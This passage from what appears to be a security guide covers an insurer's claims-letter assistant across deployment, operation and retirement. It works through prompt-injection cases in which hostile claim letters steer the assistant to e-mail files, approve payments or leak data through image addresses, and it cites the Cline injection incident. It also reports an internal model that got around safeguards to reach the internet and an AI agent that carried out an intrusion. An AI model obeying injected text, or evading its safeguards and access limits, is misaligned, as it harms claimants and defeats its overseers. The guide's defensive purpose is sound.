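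ETSI requires a tested recovery plan but only recommends being able to restore a known good state. The insurer should require both. It needs to restore the old weights together with their prompt, filter settings and permissions, because nobody has tested the old weights with a new prompt. During the pilot, the platform manager can switch back to the previous version, run 50 test letters and record how long this took. The first release has no earlier version to restore, so the team should practise switching the assistant off and letting clerks work without it.

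### What changes when the model gets tools

Suppose the insurer wants the assistant to search the claims archive, open claim files and send e-mail. When the model could only write answers, a successful prompt injection produced bad advice, which a clerk might notice and ignore. With these tools, the same injection can make the model act before anyone reads its answer.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that designers should assume an attacker can make a model use any tool it has, because models can confuse instructions with data. The worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

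The hostile letter can reach the model even if no clerk pastes it in. It might arrive in March and go into the archive. When another clerk asks about water damage in May, the assistant's search returns the letter, and its hidden instructions enter the prompt with the question. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces nearly all attacks through tools to this problem: the text that tools return carries no mark showing how far the model should trust it.

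Testing parts separately can also miss a dangerous combination of abilities. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let a prompt injection steal data: reading private data, processing untrusted content and communicating externally. An assistant that handles claim letters can hardly avoid the first two, but it may not need the third.

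In May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents, systems that act with some independence (CISA, 2026). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the guidance recommends introducing tools gradually. The insurer could launch with only archive search and repeat the injection tests before adding each new tool.

### Removing the permission to send e-mail

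A model that barely passes the insurer's injection test could still follow the instructions in about 68 hostile letters a year. Suppose each of those letters tells the assistant to e-mail another claimant's file to an outside address. The table compares adding a filter on outgoing messages with removing the assistant's permission to send such e-mails.

| Protection | Files sent out in a year | If attackers find wording that defeats the extra filter |
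|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 68 | 68 |
| Extra filter that stops 90% | About 7 | 68 |
| No permission to send external e-mail | 0 | 0 |

To keep a prompt injection from making the assistant send e-mail, engineers should remove the assistant's mail credentials and have the mail server reject its messages. If the server enforces this restriction, it works whether or not anyone detects the injection, while a filter's success depends on how attackers word the injection. A line in the system prompt telling the assistant not to send e-mail would be much weaker, because the model could fail to follow it.

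The insurer still needs its filters, because instructions injected into a letter can change the advice a clerk reads. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detection complements limits on what tools can do but can't replace them. Engineers also have to close less obvious routes by which data can leave the company. For example, if an answer can include a picture from an outside website, an attacker could get the model to put claim details in the picture's address, and the clerk's browser would send them to that website when it loaded the picture.

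Removing the permission is somewhat less convenient for clerks. If they send 5,000 replies a day and need 20 seconds to copy each one into their own e-mail program, the copying takes about 28 hours of work a day. Spread over 3,000 people, that is 33 seconds each, which seems acceptable. CSC Isle of Man, the island's cyber security centre, suggests a milder rule that requires a person to approve each external e-mail. This keeps the convenience, but a clerk who approves 40 messages in a row may stop reading them.

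### Narrowing the remaining permissions

*ToolFence* (2026) deals with attacks in which the model uses a permitted tool but the attacker chooses the inputs. The insurer's assistant has to open claim files, so a letter containing injected instructions could make it open the wrong one. The application should therefore take the claim number from the clerk's screen and refuse any other number that the model supplies.

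David C recommends a broader rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A claimant can't look up other people's claims, so the assistant couldn't either while reading that claimant's letter. The rule is an excellent default, but it would prevent the assistant from comparing the letter with similar past claims. The insurer could give the assistant totals and averages from those claims instead of the files.

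Engineers can find unneeded permissions by removing them one at a time and checking whether the work still succeeds. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for AI coding agents, using the software's functional tests to judge the result. If the insurer's assistant has 12 permissions, the team could remove each in turn and run the 2,000 test letters after each removal. The team should restore a permission if removing it breaks something, and otherwise leave it off while testing the rest. If it restored every permission before testing the next, two permissions that can replace each other would both look unnecessary, and removing both would stop the assistant from working.

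### What the developer must hand over

Operators can set sensible permissions only if they know the model's weaknesses. The table lists what ETSI expects developers to give operators, with invented examples of what could happen at the insurer without it.

| Information | Status in ETSI's standard | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer could not resolve | Required | IT operations connects a payment tool to a model that sometimes obeys letters |
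| Hashes of the model's components | Required | An untested, compressed copy goes live |
| Test findings | Recommended | Operations relaxes the filter to reduce false alarms, unaware that the model passed only with the stricter setting |
| Intended scope and limitations | Recommended | Underwriters start using the assistant to price health policies |
| Sources of training data | Recommended | Nobody can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affects the live model |
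| Suggested review frequency | Recommended | The first review takes place after an incident |

The insurer should require all six. Operators have to tell users about the system's limitations and likely failures, and they can't do that if the developer hasn't told them.

At the insurer, developer and operator are two departments of one company, so no contract requires either to put anything in writing. Suppose testers find that four of 1,000 injections change the assistant's advice, and the data scientists accept this because a clerk checks every payment. Six months later, operations lets the assistant pay claims under €200 without a clerk's approval. Each decision is reasonable given what that department knew, but together they let an outsider use an injection to get their own claim paid. The hand-over document should therefore state the assumption behind each accepted weakness, such as "safe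 only while a clerk approves all payments", and the service manager should sign it.

### Internal service, hosted interface or published weights

The form of release determines which controls the developer can still use afterwards. A developer can restrict the model to its own staff as an internal service, host it on its own machines and let outside customers send requests, or publish the weights, as the developer of the insurer's base model did.

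| Later control | Internal service | Hosted interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a user's access | Yes | Yes, though the user may open another account | No |
| Change filters and rate limits | Yes | Yes | No, each holder decides |
| Log requests and investigate misuse | Yes | Yes, within contracts and privacy law | No |
| Patch or replace the model | Yes | Yes, though customers may need time to adapt | Only for holders who choose to update |
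| Shut the model down | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers who offer a model through a hosted interface keep most of their controls, but they also open the model to outsiders, some of whom will create accounts to attack it. ETSI therefore requires these developers to protect the interface against such attacks, for example with rate limits. It also recommends giving operators preview access to new versions so that updates don't break their systems.

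A developer cannot recall published weights or patch the copies that others hold. ETSI requires contingency plans for systems that developers can't update, but a developer who makes a plan after publication can do little more than warn people and offer a better version. Publishing weights therefore needs stricter approval than the other two forms of release.

Publication also lets the insurer run its base model on machines it controls, keep claim letters away from the publisher and go on using a version that works. But the insurer has to watch for announced flaws and install the fixes itself. It should not publish its own fine-tuned weights or adapter, since either may contain memorised letters.

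### Use inside the developer's own company

AI developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. For security purposes, this counts as deployment because the model can already reach real data and systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A security check required only before customer release would have come too late to prevent this.

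The insurer could make a similar mistake if a data scientist used the newly trained model to label the next quarter's letters before the testers had finished with it. If the model has a planted tendency to approve certain claims, that tendency could pass into the new training data. The insurer should allow only testing of the model until it passes the gate after evaluation.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes such a rule for leading developers. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, before using it for anything except safety tests. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early. To check compliance, the auditor could compare the filing date with the log of first use.

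### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a narrower waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. As worded, the commitment restricts only one kind of internal use and does not require the model to pass a test.

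Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It did so because the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

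Critics object that the 14-day wait is too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond the company's control, so the waits would add 84 days in total. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

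In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland calls this delay "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method, but wants much longer waits. Amodei proposes that the law require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should slow down whether or not its competitors do.

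The critics are probably right that 14 days will do little to slow AI development, but their estimates don't measure what testers might find in that time. Two weeks is long enough to discover a serious fault before the model helps to build its successor. For security, the pause on general releases is the better safeguard because it depends on the filters improving rather than on a fixed period. Its weakness is that Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access", which should allow them to challenge that decision.

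## Delivery: running and maintaining the service

Once the assistant is open to all 3,000 staff, the service manager has to notice attacks and faults, respond to them and keep the system up to date. All of this depends on logging requests as they happen, because log entries can't be created afterwards.

### What to log, and for how long

An investigator should be able to work out what the model read, what it answered and what it did. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the fields that make this possible. For each request, the insurer could record:

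- the time, the clerk's account and a session number that links the requests in one conversation
- the clerk's text and every letter or file that the assistant fetched
- the answer
- each tool call, with its inputs and results
- the versions of the model, system prompt, filter and settings
- the response time and the length of the input and output

The versions matter because the same letter can get a different answer under a different system prompt. Lengths and times are useful for spotting someone copying data in bulk or trying to overload the service.

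Storing the logs costs little, since 30,000 requests a day, at two kilobytes for each letter and two for each answer, add up to about 44 gigabytes a year. The bigger problem is privacy, because the logs contain claimants' medical and bank details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) call for software that masks sensitive details before storing a log entry, and for a record of everyone who opens the logs. But masking can destroy evidence. If a hostile letter contains instructions for the assistant to recommend payment to a certain bank account, the fraud team needs that account number. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises firms to decide how to balance privacy and investigation before an incident, and accepts that both will be compromised to some extent.

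ETSI doesn't say how long to keep the logs, and the Cloud Security Alliance leaves the period to policy and law. The insurer could keep detailed records for a short time and sparse ones for longer:

| Record | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90 days, or until an investigation closes | Two security staff together |
| Masked text | One year | Service manager and security team |
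| Times, accounts, claim numbers, versions and tool names, without any text | Three years | Service manager and security team |

The last row is there because firms often discover breaches late. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes research by the security company Dragos, which found attackers copying customers' prompts inside three AI hosting firms. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the firms knew until the researchers told them. An insurer in that position would need at least four months of claim numbers to know which claimants to warn. It wouldn't need the full text, because the letters are still in the claims archive.

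ETSI also requires operators to tell users how their data will be used and stored, including whether employees will review it. The operator should therefore tell clerks that security staff may read what they type.

Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones and misconfigured one, which stopped publishing some of the records of changes to customers' keys, users and projects. The company had no alert for a fall in log volume and learned of the problem from a customer's complaint in February 2026. Engineers fixed the fault in under two and a half hours, but they couldn't recover the record of who had made the changes during the gap. The insurer can guard against this by comparing the number of log entries each hour with the server's request count.

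### Telling attack, drift and malfunction apart

If clerks start complaining that the assistant gives bad advice, somebody may be attacking it, the letters may have changed, or an engineer may have broken something. Each cause needs its own measure.

For attacks, the insurer can count the alarms from its injection detector and group them by sender and wording.

For drift, it can compare the mix of incoming letters with the mix at launch. A common measure is the population stability index:

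PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of letters in category i at launch and qᵢ is the share now. For example, after the insurer introduces flood cover, water damage might rise from 10% to 25% of letters, while vehicles fall from 50% to 40%, other home claims from 20% to 17% and health from 20% to 18%. The index is then 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large, so 0.17 justifies a closer look but not automatic retraining. The index can't detect changes within a category. If burst pipes and flooded cellars both count as water damage, one could replace the other without changing the index.

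Claims staff should therefore also grade 200 recent answers a week. At 94% accuracy, they would find 12 errors on average. If 19 or more errors trigger an investigation, about 3% of weeks will produce a false alarm. If accuracy dropped to 90%, each week would have about a 63% chance of triggering an investigation, so the insurer would probably notice within two weeks.

The insurer can detect malfunctions by sending the same 200 letters through the live service every night and comparing the answers with those from launch day. Because the letters stay the same, a change in many of the answers means that something in the system has changed.

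| What the insurer sees | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed letters get different answers | Malfunction | Hashes of the weights, then recent changes to prompts and settings |
| The fixed letters get the same answers, but accuracy on recent letters falls | Drift | Which kinds of letter have become more common |
| Bad answers cluster around one sender, phrase or bank account | Attack | The letters themselves |

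The categories overlap, since an attack that replaces the weights would at first look like a malfunction. This is why checking the hashes comes first. The Coalition for Secure AI also treats drift as a possible sign of poisoning.

### Working through 178 alarms a day

Of the insurer's 30,000 daily requests, 30 are hostile. Suppose its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It then raises 28.5 real alarms and about 150 false ones, or 178 in total. Only 16% are real, even though the detector is right about more than 99% of all requests. In general:

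share of alarms that are real = s × h / (s × h + f × (1 − h))

where h is the hostile share of requests, s the share of hostile requests that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Because h is only 0.001, even a small f produces far more false alarms than real ones. If attackers lost interest and sent three hostile requests a day, the same detector would be right in only 2% of its alarms.

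Reading 178 alarms a day at two minutes each takes about six hours. The insurer can change the detector's threshold or add an automated second check that runs only on the flagged requests. The table is based on the assumption that this check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones.

| Set-up | Alarms for staff | Share real | Hostile requests missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
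| Original threshold (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 178 | 16% | 1.5 | 5.9 hours |
| Higher threshold (80%, 0.1%) | 54 | 44% | 6 | 1.8 hours |
| Lower threshold (99%, 2%) | 629 | 5% | 0.3 | 21 hours |
| Original threshold and second check | 41 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.4 hours |
| Lower threshold and second check | 87 | 31% | 3.3 | 2.9 hours |

All figures are per day. A missed request succeeds only if the model complies with it, but nobody will look at it either way.

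On these assumptions, the second check produces fewer alarms and fewer misses than the higher threshold. Among the set-ups that one person can handle, having someone read every alarm looks safest, provided they read carefully. Someone who sees five false alarms for every real one will start to skim. If they overlook one real alarm in ten, the insurer misses 4.4 hostile requests a day, the same number as with the second check.

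The second check only helps if it makes different mistakes from the detector. It could, for instance, examine what the assistant did with the letter instead of the letter's wording. If the check is a language model, it also has to process the hostile text, so the same injection might work on it. The insurer should give it no tools and accept only "yes" or "no" as its answer.

The causes of the false alarms are also worth investigating. Claim letters often contain sentences such as "please disregard our previous letter", which closely resemble injections. An engineer could exempt that sentence, but an attacker could then use it.

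Misses are harder to count. With the original threshold, about one unflagged request in 20,000 is hostile, so staff might read unflagged requests for four months before finding one. The insurer can instead send 100 known injections a month through the live service and count the alarms. If the detector catches 95, its true detection rate for such attacks is probably between 89% and 98%, though it is likely to be lower for new kinds of attack.

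### Responding to an incident

Suppose a clerk reports on a Saturday that the assistant recommended paying a €9,000 claim that the policy clearly excludes.

Microsoft wants firms to have at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes, before they know the cause. The insurer could switch off archive search and other tools, return to the previous model version, or close the service. Disabling tools is usually the best first step against an injection, since the previous version may be just as vulnerable. Returning to that version makes more sense if the fault appeared right after an update. The duty officer needs written authority to do either, because attacks can happen at weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish.

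**Preserving evidence.** The Coalition for Secure AI wants forensic copies made before containment, but Microsoft advises acting fast. A script can do both by copying the logs, prompts, settings and fetched documents, recording the hash of the running weights, and then disabling the tools. The weights don't need copying if their hash matches that of the signed version. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026) also recommends saving the sampling settings, which control how random each answer is.

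**Find the phase in which the fault entered.** Engineers can replay the request in a test environment and change one part at a time:

| Change | Where the fault probably entered if it disappears |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspicious sentence from the letter | Delivery, through a hostile letter |
| Restore the approved weights, prompt and settings | Deployment, or a later change to the live system |
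| Use the base model instead of the fine-tuned one | Preparation, through the training letters, or development |

If the fault persists after all three changes, it probably came with the base model. Answers vary, so each replay needs many runs. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs and a 4% chance of not appearing in 30. Even then, the investigation may not find a single cause, because the training data, the fetched letters and the clerk's question can combine to produce a fault. The team should also ask which later gate should have caught the fault.

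**A complete repair includes cancelling any credentials the flaw may have exposed.** The maker of the coding assistant Cline used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports, and attackers could inject instructions through a report's title. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline's developers fixed this on 9 February 2026, about half an hour after a researcher disclosed the flaw publicly. Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing key to release an unauthorised version of Cline's software. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry notes that the key was still valid. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours and describes the added program as harmless.

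The insurer should add the attack and several dozen variations to its test set, run the usual release tests, and then restore the tools one at a time. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with criteria for ending it. The insurer could, for example, end each period after ten working days without a similar case. Legal reporting deadlines continue to run during the repair.

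### Why engineers can't patch a model like software

The insurer can patch its serving software, libraries and operating system in the normal way. A programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and repeats the attack to confirm that it no longer works.

A model has no single line of code that can be corrected to remove a weakness. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, each of which affects many answers. Training it to refuse one attack may leave a reworded version working, and may also make it refuse letters it used to handle well. Passing a retest proves little because the model's output varies. Some weaknesses, such as confusing instructions with data, come from how language models work in general.

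Operators therefore use other measures to compensate for the weakness. Microsoft divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, staff block the known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they extend the block to related variations. The lasting repair, such as a better filter or a changed model, takes days or weeks. Microsoft regards lists of blocked phrases only as an emergency measure, and that seems right, since an attacker can rephrase a sentence in a few minutes.

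At the insurer, the first two stages might be to block the sentence from the €9,000 letter and then flag anything similar. The lasting repair might be to leave the model unchanged and have the application compare each recommended payment with the policy's exclusions, so that the same injection would have much less effect. Retraining is slower and riskier because the new version has to go through every test again.

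### The Fireworks breach and Notion's customers

Notion makes software for writing and sharing documents, and offers an assistant called Notion AI. The company used a supplier, Fireworks AI, to run open-weight models and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand their own use of AI. The November dates below come from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), and the October dates from Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

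| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers a breach |
| 23 October | Criminals attack a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks's development machines |
| 24 October | They reach those machines and run their own program on them |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small data set, which contains only synthetic test data |
| 3 November | By morning, Notion has cut all connections to Fireworks |
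| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that customer data may be involved |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final data set, which includes Notion AI chats |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Some controls worked. Notion disconnected its supplier overnight, before it knew that customers were affected. Most of the stolen chats had no label showing who wrote them, and they didn't include the results of tool calls. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the breach affected fewer than 1% of workspaces.

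The main failure was data retention. Cornelißen reports that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, and quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its live services. Both companies' statements could be true if the chats were in a stored data set and not in live traffic.

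Notification was slow too. 杨 adds that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. Fireworks first warned Notion nine days later, and Notion's customers heard 16 days after the detection. Notion's quick deletion of the data may also have made it harder to identify affected customers. Notion deleted the data two days before learning that customers might be affected, then identified them from a data set that Fireworks supplied.

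Other Fireworks customers had different problems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driving licence data at Uber, whose alerts never fired. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored logs from coding agents. These poorly protected logs made the breach worse because they contained unmasked credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace.

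A promise to keep no data needs checking. Dragos found a way to check by putting unique web links and credentials into about two million prompts. Each link or credential appeared nowhere else, so any use of it meant that somebody had read the prompt. The insurer could send an invented letter containing such a link through its rented machines every week. A single visit to the link would be a serious warning, though a lack of visits would not prove that the promise was kept.

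### When a supplier changes the model

The insurer runs its own assistant, so no supplier can change it unannounced. But suppose the second check on alarms uses a model that another company hosts, and that company switches without notice to a version that keeps only 70% of the real alarms instead of 90%. Staff would see 35 alarms a day instead of 41, which looks like an improvement, but missed attacks would rise from 4.4 to 10 a day. The monthly test injections would reveal the change, though perhaps several weeks late.

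Operators usually guard against model updates by pinning the version, as they would with a software library, instead of requesting the model by a general name that always points to the latest one. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned interfaces. Pinning also helps investigators because, as tianpan.co warns, an operator that uses a general name may never find out which version gave a particular answer.

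Pinning a version still doesn't guarantee that the service will stay the same, because the supplier may change the filters or software around the model and will eventually withdraw the version. Dragos found one seller on an AI marketplace that secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, and another service that passed some of its traffic to that marketplace without telling customers. Customers couldn't have detected either practice from a version number. The insurer should therefore also run some of its fixed nightly letters through the second check. Pinning also carries a security risk, because an old version keeps its known weaknesses.

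The contract should also require the supplier to give advance notice of changes. Repeating the insurer's 1,000 injection attempts at ten minutes each would take one tester a little over four weeks, so thirty days' notice would leave almost no time to fix anything. Notice of 60 to 90 days is more sensible, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The insurer needs a fallback for those fixes and in case the supplier suddenly withdraws the model. It can switch off the second check and have staff read all 178 alarms, provided someone has six hours a day to do it.

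## Retirement: archiving, deleting and disposing

Suppose the insurer replaces its assistant after three years. Switching the old one off takes a minute, but its letters, weights and logs stay on many machines, and some programs may still send it requests. Catalogues offer less help here than in earlier phases. NIST's draft overlay has no retirement tag, and ETSI's standard has just two provisions on the end of life:

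- A developer or operator that decommissions a model or system must involve the data custodian and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details".
- One that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must also involve the custodian, and securely dispose of these assets.

ETSI doesn't define "applicable", and the second provision is hard to apply to shared ownership because both parties presumably keep a copy. If the insurer sold its health business along with the assistant, the sensible reading is that it would give the buyer a copy and delete its own.

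### The retirement sequence

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is more detailed. Australian government agencies must define what they are shutting down, analyse the effects, tell everyone affected, keep compliance records, wipe or reassign the machines and write a final report. With some additions, this gives the insurer eight steps:

1. Find every copy of the model and its data, and every system that depends on them.
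2. Notify users.
3. Move them to the replacement.
4. Close the interfaces.
5. Revoke keys and permissions.
6. Settle what to archive.
7. Delete the rest.
8. Record proof.

Deletion comes late because nobody can undo it. The gate before retirement already requires the insurer to mark each item for archiving or deletion. Step 6 checks those marks one last time, since a complaint or incident in the final weeks may be a reason to keep something marked for deletion. Notion's early deletion of its data at Fireworks shows the risk of skipping this check.

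Step 5 is easy to forget because an unused key causes no errors. The platform manager should cancel the assistant's credentials for archive search, the rented machines and any supplier's service, then try each one to confirm that it no longer works. The agency's addendum on AI agents, *Decommission*, also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its stored memory, and remove or reassign its tools and logs.

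### Finding copies and dependent systems

ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. If the insurer has done this, it can compare the inventory with what is on its machines.

The security team can search company storage for files whose hashes match those of the letters or weights. This finds only exact copies, not compressed weights or letters pasted into a spreadsheet. Masking makes copied letters easier to find, because each pairing of an invented name with an invented account number should appear only in the training letters. Searching for 200 of these pairings can find copied letters in almost any readable format.

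To find dependent systems, the platform manager can list every account that has called the assistant. The full logs go back only 90 days and would miss a report that runs once a year, but the insurer keeps call times and account names for three years. An announced trial closure of one working day may reveal the rest, and staff can reverse it within minutes if something important stops working.

### Notice periods

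Burke and colleagues want firms to warn users before a service ends and explain how to move to an alternative. The insurer controls its own timetable, but a firm that uses a hosted model depends on its supplier's, as these recent retirements show.

| Model and service | Notice | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's interface for developers | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
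| GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface for developers | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, in which the company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own dates, so their customers have to check those dates separately.

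OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave developers using GPT-4o only three. Fine-tuned versions are retired along with their base model, so a customer can lose its own adapted model on a date it didn't choose. OpenAI also had to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, having restored it the first time after some users said they needed more time (OpenAI, 2026).

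If the insurer's second check on alarms had used Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeating the injection tests on a replacement would take about half the notice period. That would leave about a month to choose the replacement and fix any problems found in testing, which is enough only if someone reads the notice on the day it arrives. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form.

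### Removing stored copies

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describe sanitization as making access to the data on a disk or other medium infeasible "for a given level of effort". How thorough the insurer has to be therefore depends on who might try to recover the data. Sanitization has three main methods.

**Overwriting** replaces stored data with other data. It works well on traditional hard disks. Solid-state drives move data to spread wear, so an ordinary overwrite may miss old copies. For these drives, the insurer should use the drive's own erase function.

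**Destroying the encryption key** leaves the data in place but unreadable. This suits backups, which mix the training folder with thousands of unrelated files. If the folder is encrypted with its own AES-256 key, destroying that key makes its contents unreadable in 90 nightly backups at once.

The method works only if the insurer encrypted the folder before the first backup and destroys every copy of the key. If the claims archive uses the same key, the insurer would lose the original letters too. Decrypted copies, such as the 2,000 letters on the data scientist's laptop, stay readable. On rented machines, the insurer also needs to know who holds the key. NIST (2025) added guidance on when a firm may be able to rely on keys that someone else manages.

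**Physical destruction** is the last method. Burke and colleagues suggest shredding disks or degaussing them (erasing them with a strong magnetic field). Degaussing doesn't work on solid-state drives, and the insurer can't shred a disk that belongs to its cloud provider.

### What remains in the weights

Deleting the 200,000 letters doesn't change the model trained on them. If the insurer also deletes every copy of the fine-tuned weights, the information learned from the letters is removed too, unless a later model started from those weights or was trained on the model's outputs. Erasure is harder when one claimant successfully demands it and the model has to stay in service.

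Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. Exact unlearning means retraining the model without them. For a model trained from scratch, this is extremely expensive, and as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out, it requires access to the full training data. Unlearning methods also assume that the firm knows which records to remove, and they don't identify which personal details the model has memorised.

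A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed to remove a record from a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, describes how engineers divide the data into separate parts, train a sub-model on each and combine their outputs. To remove a record, they retrain only the sub-model that used it, from the last checkpoint saved before it trained on that record.

If the letters are split into 20 parts of 10,000, one erasure would affect 5% of the training. But if 20 randomly chosen claimants request erasure at the same time, their letters fall into about 13 parts on average, and most of the reduction in retraining is lost. Each sub-model also learns from fewer letters, which may make it less accurate.

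Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One common method reverses the training objective on the deleted records, so the model predicts them less well, and trains normally on the remaining records.

### A test of approximate unlearning

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested three approximate methods on small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each run they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records and then tried to make it forget 200. A model passed only if it met three conditions together:

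- A statistical test could barely tell the deleted records from records the model had never seen in fine-tuning. The score had to be between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
- Its loss on the deleted records moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, while its loss on the other records hardly changed.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by no more than 10% on the remaining records and on a separate test set.

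For the second condition, they calculated:

shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

If the loss on the deleted records is 2.0 before, 2.4 after retraining and 2.3 after unlearning, then unlearning produces 0.75 of the shift that retraining does, which is enough. On the remaining records, the change had to stay within 20% of the same scale.

Only one combination of model and data produced valid results for all three conditions. In that combination, no tested setting of any method passed, but retraining without the records passed in all three runs. Several settings of the reverse-training method looked successful on the first condition alone, but they had wrecked the model. In the mildest of these cases, perplexity on the remaining records rose to almost 13 times its previous level.

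The first condition can also wrongly fail a model. On a collection of books, even a retrained model scored 0.257 and would have failed. The comparison books came from a different group, and the score partly reflected that difference. With comparison books from the same group, the score was 0.523. If the insurer ran such a test, it would have to compare the deleted letters with unseen letters of the same kind and period.

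The experiment covered only small models and particular settings, so it doesn't show that these methods always fail. However, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that a model can stop producing the deleted information while keeping it internally. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that further training on harmless, unrelated tasks can restore that information. The paper also cites an experiment by Deeb and Roger (2024), who made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered more than 88% of the rest.

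The insurer should therefore retrain the model. Fine-tuning on 199,999 letters is affordable, and the run record contains the settings. Waiting for the next quarterly retraining may be too slow, because EU law normally gives a firm one month to tell the person what it has done.

If the insurer keeps the previous version of a model for emergencies, an attacker may be able to recover erased data even after exact retraining. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested an attack that compares the two versions to find what was removed. On a small model, the attack's success rate was 0.5% with the new version alone, 7% with the old one alone and 12% with both. After an erasure, the insurer should store the two versions under separate access and delete the old one as soon as the new one has proved stable.

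### Which records to keep and which to delete

Burke and colleagues advise archiving the model, its training data, code and configuration for audits and possible reuse, and securely disposing of a model that nobody can reuse. The insurer can't follow all of this advice, because its training data contain personal details.

The legal duties to keep records and to erase data conflict less than they seem to. The EU AI Act's ten-year rule for high-risk systems covers documentation, not the letters or the weights themselves, so a firm can delete the letters and keep a description of the data, the hashes and the signed test reports. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for data that a firm must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

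The insurer could settle its own items like this:

| Item | Decision | Reason or method |
|---|---|---|
| Training letters and their backups | Delete | The originals stay in the claims archive; destroy the folder's key |
| Final fine-tuned weights | Keep one encrypted copy offline for two years, then delete | Investigators may need to replay a disputed answer |
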